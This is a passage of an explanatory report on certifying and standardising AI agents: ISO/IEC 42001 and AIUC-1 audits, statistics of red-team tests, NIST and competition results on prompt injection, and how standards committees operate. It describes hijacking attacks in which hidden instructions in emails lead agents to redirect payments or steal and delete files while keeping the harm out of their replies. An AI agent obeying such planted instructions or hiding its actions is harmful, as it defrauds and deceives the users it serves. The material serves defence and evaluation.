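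Much of this resembles the paperwork that the purchasing company produced under the AI RMF, but an outside body can certify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor might pick the entry "a hidden instruction could redirect payments" from the risk register, ask who owns it, and look for proof that the owner reviewed it on time. If the finance director accepted the risk in writing and followed the company's procedure, the auditor might find nothing wrong. The standard does not limit how often an agent may obey hidden instructions, and it does not require the auditor to test the agent with any.

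### Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Certification bodies, which are mostly private firms, issue them for a fee. A national accreditation body checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial. For example, BSI, the British standards and certification company, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

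Certifiers of all kinds of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. According to iTeh Standards, which sells the standard, it covers conflicts of interest and the knowledge of AI that auditors need. Without it, a firm experienced in auditing factories could assign an auditor who had never examined an AI model.

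A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It names the organisation, the standard, the dates and the scope. The scope is the most important part to check, because a vendor may have certified the team behind its customer-service chatbot but not the team that makes its purchasing agent. Auditors also check only a sample of records, so they can miss problems within the scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

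### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that had raised $15 million in early funding according to Fortune (2025), launched it in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions, which older certificates leave out.

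To certify an agent, AIUC attacks it with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, and repeats its technical tests every quarter. An audit firm such as Schellman or BSI examines the vendor's policies and operational controls. AIUC then issues the certificate, which can help the vendor buy insurance against losses the agent causes.

AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to car insurance. Drivers pay less if their cars have airbags, and Kvist thinks a vendor whose agent passes the audit could get better terms too. Insurers have supported product testing before. US fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s.

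Commercial roles are much less separated here than in ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, sells the insurance and accredits its own auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC also identifies gaps and helps the client close them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from selling advice on the management systems they certify, because they would be judging their own work.

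Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings became too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a real incentive, but only for losses that the insurance covers. If a certified vendor buys no insurance, or its policy excludes thefts from the vendor's customers, a weak certificate costs AIUC nothing directly, and the damage to its reputation might come years later.

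AIUC-1 also has no definition of an agent, so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the model version, tools and data flows they will use. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the vendor replaced its model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested it.

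### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a vendor reports that its testers attacked its agent 300 times and never succeeded. The true success rate of such attacks could still be above 0%, because a rare event can easily fail to appear in 300 tries.

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attacks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

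chance of no successes = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the upper limit, a statistician looks for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 attacks the answer is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a success. There is a convenient approximation, which works well when *n* is more than about 30:

95% upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

With a limit of 1% and a loss of $4,000 per success, two random attacks a month would produce an expected loss of at most 2 × 0.01 × $4,000, or $80 a month, well within the finance director's tolerance of $500. But emails cost almost nothing, so a determined thief could send 100. At a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

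| Attacks in the test, all unsuccessful | Upper bound per attack | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | More than 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are the worst cases consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower. But the vendor needs about 3,000 attacks, all of them unsuccessful, to lower the upper bound on a thief's chance of success in 100 tries to about 10%. The number of attacks per type of risk matters too. If an agent resists 5,600 attacks spread evenly over 14 types of risk, each type gets only 400, and the upper bound on the success rate per attempt to redirect a payment is 0.75%.

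### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that each test attack is drawn independently from the attacks the agent will meet in use, but test attacks are often much more alike. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection may contain one attack thousands of times in different words. If the 300 attacks were ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and the rewordings made no difference, the vendor would have tested only ten attacks, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 26%.

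Repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack broke through Claude Opus 4.5's defences in 4.7% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some attacks work quite often while others hardly ever do, and repeating the weak ones achieves little.

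So the 63% in the example is probably too high for a thief who keeps sending the same email, and it may be too low for one who studies each failure and writes a better email. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every successful attack. A tester who read only the agent's final reply could miss a changed account number.

The result also applies only to the agent that the testers attacked. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

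A new model may respond differently to the same white letters, and a new tool gives the thief another target. Even adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "follow suppliers' payment instructions promptly", can matter. After such a change, the earlier 300 attacks are evidence only about the previous version of the agent. The company can rerun them, but it also needs new attacks that target whatever has changed.

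### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's CAISI, describes early experiments on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. CAISI staff tested the agents with AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

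The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against the tested model. Staff from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, to avoid measuring only how well the attacks fitted particular tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's systems.

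A second experiment covered five attack tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The attacks' average success rate was 57% after one try and 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of succeeding on each try, almost all would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some tasks were evidently much harder to trigger than others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately, because stealing files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

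The model in these experiments is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between 11% and 81% is the more lasting result. A vendor that tests only with published attacks may be measuring only how well its developers have prepared for them.

### Larger competitions and newer models

Human attackers competing for prizes provide a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

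Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so a buyer cannot infer a model's security from its general ability.

These percentages depend partly on what the organisers counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A vendor that quotes a success rate should therefore state the total it was calculated from.

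The participants also had advantages that a thief would usually lack, since they could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. However, they could not adapt an attack over several messages, as a thief corresponding with the purchasing agent could. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

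CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that broke a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A tester who uses attacks collected from a weaker model could therefore overestimate the security of a more robust one.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan uses the successful attacks to build a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Most successes came when the model operated a graphical interface. The success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in those scenarios and 0.0% in tool-use scenarios, which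 are closest to the purchasing agent's work. Attacks on the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and the rate for most other models was between 24% and 53%.

This is a large improvement on the models of 2025, but Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that had worked against several other models. To make the comparison fair, Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions, since targeted models usually do worse. But an attacker who wrote emails specifically for Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more than 1.0% of the time, as NIST's staff did with the older Claude.

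The test also partly measured an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes some risky requests to it. This happened in about half of the coding runs and 23% of runs overall. Customers get the same arrangement, so the test was realistic, but the result could change if Anthropic changed the rule for passing on requests, even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

Changing the test can also change the scores. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries against Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic released it. In September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a benchmark with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The Decoder also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

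Other benchmarks give less reassuring results. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules did. This gap of about four percentage points, due only to the scoring method, is larger than many of the differences vendors advertise between products. The averages include several old models, so they probably overstate the risk from the best current ones. Attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

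### NIST's drafts on evaluation practice

Buyers could compare results more easily if testers followed common rules, and NIST has started to write some. Its draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the results. A companion report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's score on the questions in a benchmark from its likely score on the wider set of similar questions. A buyer needs the second figure, though it is more uncertain, because real attacks, such as malicious emails, will differ from those in the benchmark.

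In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability people gain by using an AI system, so this draft is more relevant to what a model could help someone do than to whether a stranger can take control of an agent.

None of these documents sets out a standard hijacking test with a fixed number of attempts and a rule for what counts as success. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted saw a need for something similar. They ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. Irregular, which employs three of the authors, sells both red-teaming and auditing services.

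### What vendors disclose

Most vendors publish little that a buyer could check. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about external testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a published safety report on the agent itself and not just on its underlying model. According to the Index's website, these four were also the only ones among the 13 most autonomous agents with any published safety evaluation of the agent.

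Certificates and similar assurances were much more common. The researchers found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Vendors usually cited standards such as ISO 27001, on information security, or SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. One vendor, HubSpot, named the company that had tested its agent product by trying to break into it, but did not publish the methods or results. A buyer could therefore easily find a vendor that has several of these assurances but publishes no figure for how often its agent follows an outsider's instructions.

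The index shows what vendors publish, and they may have tested more than that. Some vendors share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. However, Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it gives no direct information about agents sold only for purchasing.

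### Whether audits and certificates change conduct

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

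The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or uses one and considers it exempt. An employer with an embarrassing audit result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply. AIUC-1 leaves vendors similar discretion over what counts as an agent.

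Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same employers. The two studies provide evidence about whether employers published audits but little about how audits affected the employers that had them, because neither study measured whether hiring became fairer.

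Researchers have studied the ISO standards for much longer, with more encouraging results. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's study of more than 3,700 US facilities, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with air pollution law.

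Such studies are prone to selection bias, because companies choose whether to get certified and well-run companies may do so more often. In a hypothetical market, 100 careful vendors each have one agent incident a year, and 100 careless vendors each have five. If 60 of the careful vendors and ten of the careless ones get certified, and certification doesn't change their conduct, the certified vendors will average 1.6 incidents and the others 3.8. Someone who compared the averages could wrongly conclude that certification had cut incidents by more than half.

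Levine and Toffel reduced this problem by matching companies on characteristics such as industry, size and earlier growth, and Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model of which facilities join. Neither method can fully account for factors the researchers could not observe, such as a new manager who both improves the factory and wants a certificate. Better survival among companies with ISO 9001 is also no evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 makes agents harder to hijack, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for comparable studies.

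A certificate can also be useful without changing anyone's conduct. In the example of the imaginary vendors, a buyer who picked a certified vendor at random would expect 1.6 incidents a year instead of 3.8. This advantage shrinks if careless vendors learn to pass the audit cheaply.

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes one in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group among 473 factories. In that group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors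 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment concerned smokestacks and wastewater, which are easier to measure than an agent's behaviour, but it gives fairly strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects both their reports and the conduct of the companies they audit. Under both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. A large buyer or an insurer could change this by picking the auditor itself and repeating a few of the tests.

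### The case for management-system standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit reveals little about how an agent responds to attacks. A test of the agent can measure this precisely, but the result may no longer apply once the vendor replaces the model. Someone must then notice the change, order a new test and have the authority to delay the release if the agent fails, and a management system assigns those responsibilities.

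Many failures are unrelated to how the model responds to an attack, so a red team would not find them. For example, an auditor with a list of staff and a list of keys could discover in an afternoon that the engineer who could switch off the agent left in March, or that nobody cancelled the payment key of an old version. The audit process is also the same for every kind of AI system, so a company does not need a separate certificate for each of its systems.

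A company whose only AI system is the purchasing agent, with an expected fraud loss of $1,600 a month, might spend more on certification than it could save. It could instead follow the useful parts of the standard without paying for a certificate, and spend the money on testing attacks against a copy of its agent.

For a vendor with many customers, testing the agent and auditing the management system work better together. The vendor could adopt a rule in its management system that any change of model, tool or instructions must be tested with 3,000 new attacks before release, including some by people outside the company. At the next annual audit, the auditor would compare the list of releases with the test records. If the vendor had changed the model four times but tested it only once, the auditor would find a serious failing that a good score on that test would have hidden.

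## How standards are written, by whom and how fast

An auditor can only check a vendor's records against requirements that someone has already written. Suppose that, after its experience with the white letters, the purchasing company wants a general requirement that no agent may change a payee's bank account until a person has confirmed the change, and that the log must name that person. The company could take this *confirmation rule* to a formal standards body, NIST or an open-source protocol project.

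### Formal standards at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, which ISO says dates from 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies such as BSI. A company that wants a rule added to a standard would therefore have to join its national body's AI committee, often for a fee, and persuade the other members to propose it.

The national bodies vote on whether to start a project. They had twelve weeks, from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, to vote on the proposal in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024). Normally two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries have to promise to provide experts. The experts write a working draft and then a committee draft, on which the national bodies comment. The national bodies then vote on a draft international standard,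 which passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The experts deal with the remaining comments, and ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a final vote.

A proposal usually takes about three years to become a standard, so one made in January 2027 would probably be finished around the start of 2030. Some projects take longer. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25566*, the first ballot on a document about AI terminology opened on 30 October 2024, but ISO still listed it as a newly registered project in June 2026. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) agreed, over a British objection, to delay a taxonomy of AI methods by nine months, to April 2027.

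CEN and CENELEC use a similar procedure. National bodies run a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft, and then hold a formal vote. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). One shortcut is to adopt an existing international standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites a 2023 report which found that 35% of CEN's standards came directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC.

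### Drafts and comments at NIST

NIST staff draft its frameworks, anyone can comment, and the staff decide what to change without a vote. The purchasing company could email NIST the confirmation rule as a comment on the draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which was open for comment for 39 days. NIST could adopt or ignore it.

The AI RMF took about two years to produce. Congress ordered it in a law passed in January 2021, and NIST asked for information that July, published two drafts in 2022 and released version 1.0 in January 2023. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, so most of the work on the framework predated the products many companies later applied it to.

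### Proposals to protocol projects

Anyone can propose a change to MCP on the project's public pages, but a small group of maintainers decides which proposals to accept. They have released five versions in about 20 months. A2A went from its first release to version 1.0 in 11 months.

The confirmation rule could therefore be in MCP within a year if the maintainers accepted it. They might well refuse, because they have so far only recommended that a person be able to stop a tool call. They could also reasonably argue that a protocol used for weather forecasts should not contain rules about bank accounts.

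### Standards and new models compared

Models change faster than any of these documents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and at least four more models by September 2026 (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), or about one every two and a half months.

| Document | Who decides | Typical time | New models from one company in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of MCP | Maintainers | 5 months | 2 |
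| NIST framework, judging by the AI RMF | NIST staff | 2 years | 10 |
| ISO/IEC standard | National bodies | 3 years | 14 |
| European standard | National bodies | 6 years | 29 |

A new model doesn't necessarily make a standard out of date. The confirmation rule would be as useful for the fourteenth model as for the first, because it concerns how a company pays its suppliers. But a fixed list of test attacks would probably be obsolete before a committee finished voting on it. Slow procedures are therefore tolerable for standards that cover duties and records, but poorly suited to those that cover tests and message formats.

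The European Commission wants to cut the average time it takes to develop a European standard to four years. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal includes clearer deadlines and would let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release 19 new models in four years.

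### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It has three parts, which NIST calls pillars:

- helping industry develop standards for agents, and keeping the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols
- researching the security and identity of agents

According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use as a starting point. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols. NIST also develops security tests, partly so that customers can compare products.

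Two requests for comment were already open when the initiative began. CAISI had asked in January about the security of agents, with answers due on 9 March. Its request covered topics including the threats that come with tool use, human supervision, testing before release and the monitoring of agents in use, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NCCoE had asked for comments on its paper on agent identity by 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions in April, where organisations in finance, health care and education could explain what was stopping them from adopting AI.

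Some observers were impatient. A critic named Phipps, quoted by longform.social, mocked an initiative for promising American dominance when its "first concrete deliverable is a listening session in April."

NIST has since published a summary of the comments and two blog posts on agent identity, the *Key Practices*, a report on its incident workshop, and drafts of the attack taxonomy and the SI RMF 2.0.

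Not all of this work resulted from the initiative. NIST says the workshop report was a response to a federal directive, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. None of these documents is a technical standard that a tester could check an agent against, and two of the most substantial are still drafts. The practice guide on agent identity has not yet been published.

Ten months is not long compared with the time it took to write the AI RMF. Pillars one and two also depend mostly on other organisations, so their results would appear in documents that NIST does not publish. But a company that bought an agent in February may have changed the agent's model four times by now, and would have had to choose its controls mostly from older guidance.

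### The European committee JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cyber security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
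| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts and find problems with their detail, structure and scope |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes, and CEN-CENELEC expects to finish in 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | The Commission makes a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC decide to let some standards skip the formal vote |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
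| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported the first missed deadline. The second deadline was also too early for most of the standards. The Council of the EU published slides that projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

In *What happened*, adamleonsmith attributes the delays to the complexity of the subject, the tight timetable and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, says a dispute over the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. An expert on the committee told the group that large technology companies had pushed to use that standard for the AI Act.

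The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it uses "risk" differently from the AI Act. The standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, and the Act with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, the employer may lose little because it has plenty of others, but the rejected applicants lose the chance of a job.

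JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, which sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system, including documentation and change control. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard written to support the AI Act and says others will follow on risk management, cyber security and logging.

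The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the amended Act will take full effect in 2028, so JTC 21 has more time to finish the remaining standards.

None of the ten subjects is specifically about agents. A vendor of a recruitment agent could use EN 18286, which would require a procedure for testing changes but would not specify which attacks to test. The confirmation rule might fit into the work on human oversight, but it would then apply only to high-risk systems, which probably do not include the purchasing agent.

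### Work on agents at ISO/IEC, at IEEE and in China

SC 42 defined "AI agent" in its 2022 vocabulary standard, before most companies had AI agents. The definition covers any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve goals, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Newer projects on ISO/IEC JTC 1's list, such as guidance on human oversight, could apply to agents along with other AI systems. SC 42 does not seem to have published a standard devoted to agents.

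The engineering association IEEE has a project more directly about agents, the *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It received approval to begin on 10 September 2025. IEEE normally gives such projects up to four years, so the standard could arrive as late as 2029.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, a year after the first version. Like the AI RMF, it covers AI in general. Chinese developers also started the Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project for connecting agents. How far Chinese bodies have got with formal standards for agents is less clear from public documents in English, so a foreign supplier would have good reason to follow that work in Chinese.

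### Whether companies dominate the committees

Critics object that companies write the rules for their own products. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for members of JTC 21 and found 143. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. At least four worked for Microsoft and four for IBM.

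The list is incomplete, since the Commission mentioned more than 200 experts. It may also overrepresent consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their membership on LinkedIn.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants. But in a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The survey results are on a private platform, so outsiders cannot see how many members replied.

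Both counts could be roughly correct. If the survey treated consultants as independent experts, counting the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list the same way would reduce the companies' share from 55% to 38%. The disagreement would then be about whether consultants are independent. That depends on who pays them, and members do not have to disclose their clients.

Membership counts also reveal little about votes, because national bodies cast the votes and each decides its position in its own committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and that 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert recalled that people from seven countries supported the same view and turned out to have the same manager.

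The purchasing company would be at a disadvantage here too, because it might be able to afford one membership fee but not an employee who spends half the year in meetings. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

The Commission replies that the work requires expertise which firms have. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a good reason to involve companies, since an engineer who has built an agent's payment tool will notice an unworkable requirement sooner than most outsiders, but it is a much weaker reason to keep participants' employers and clients secret.

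The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also suggests that large companies do not always win. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard, yet JTC 21 wrote its own. The convenor of the working group responsible came from Small Business Standards, an association of smaller firms. But the companies that preferred the international standard could keep using it during the year of delay, so they may have benefited from the dispute even though they lost it.

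Public money can make participation more equal. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers all standards work, from toys to batteries, so only a small part can go to AI. These groups also have no vote. The Commission's October proposal would strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society and universities, but a right to attend does little for groups that cannot pay someone to go.

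### Closed meetings and paywalls

CEN-CENELEC does not allow members to share working documents outside the participating bodies. Its code of conduct also restricts them from revealing other attendees' identities or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman (2026), who closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

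The public enquiry lets outsiders comment on a complete draft, which defenders of the process count in its favour, but the fast track of October 2025 made the enquiry less valuable. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the purchasing company had pointed out a serious gap in such a draft, companies could have followed the faulty version for years before the committee fixed it. CEN and CENELEC describe the measure as exceptional and temporary.

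Readers also have to pay for many finished standards. ISO, IEC and the national bodies rely partly on income from sales, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, among the best sellers. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. A company can afford that, but a journalist or a supplier who wants to know what a certificate means may not buy a whole series of standards.

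In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law can require the Commission to disclose harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286, but not for drafts. Its October proposal would put the cited standards in free online repositories, but most international standards would remain for sale. NIST's publications and the MCP specification are free to read, and so are their drafts.

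If standards bodies lost their income from sales, they would need another way to pay their staff. Higher membership fees would favour large companies even more, so public funding seems the safer replacement.

### Value judgements in technical standards

Under the AI Act, the risk that remains after a provider's safeguards must be "acceptable". An engineer can measure how often a recruitment agent rejects qualified women and qualified men, but no measurement can determine how large a difference between the two rates is acceptable. Before the AI Act, the EU used harmonised standards mainly for product safety, such as limiting how easily a toy catches fire, and not to protect fundamental rights.

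Committees often avoid setting a limit themselves by specifying a process. A standard might require the provider to choose a limit, test against it and record the result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. A provider could comply by choosing a generous limit and documenting it carefully.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the law forbid using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Legislators would make those choices, and standards committees would work out how to test whether a product respected them. For example, a legislature could require a person to approve every new bank account, and a committee could specify the log field that records the approval.

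This division of labour is sensible, but someone has to interpret words like "acceptable", which legislators tend to use when they cannot agree on a number or foresee every use. In its checklist for harmonised standards, the Commission tells committees both to avoid interpreting legal requirements and to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee therefore risks breaking the first instruction if it sets a limit, and the second if it lets each provider set its own. The Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, which gives elected politicians some control, though they would have to notice the problem in a long technical document.

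### Rivalry between states

Governments also treat standards as a way to help their own industries. NIST launched its agent initiative with a promise of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission left ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become too influential there.

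A dispute over wireless security shows how national rivalry can affect the choice of a technical standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the rule in 2004 under American pressure, and in 2006 the members of ISO and IEC chose a rival design from IEEE. Each side accused the other of unfair tactics, and the arguments were only partly about which design was more secure.

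If something similar happened with agents, the purchasing company might need one protocol for its American suppliers and another for its Chinese ones. It would have to check the confirmation rule in both, and a thief could look for the weaker of the two.

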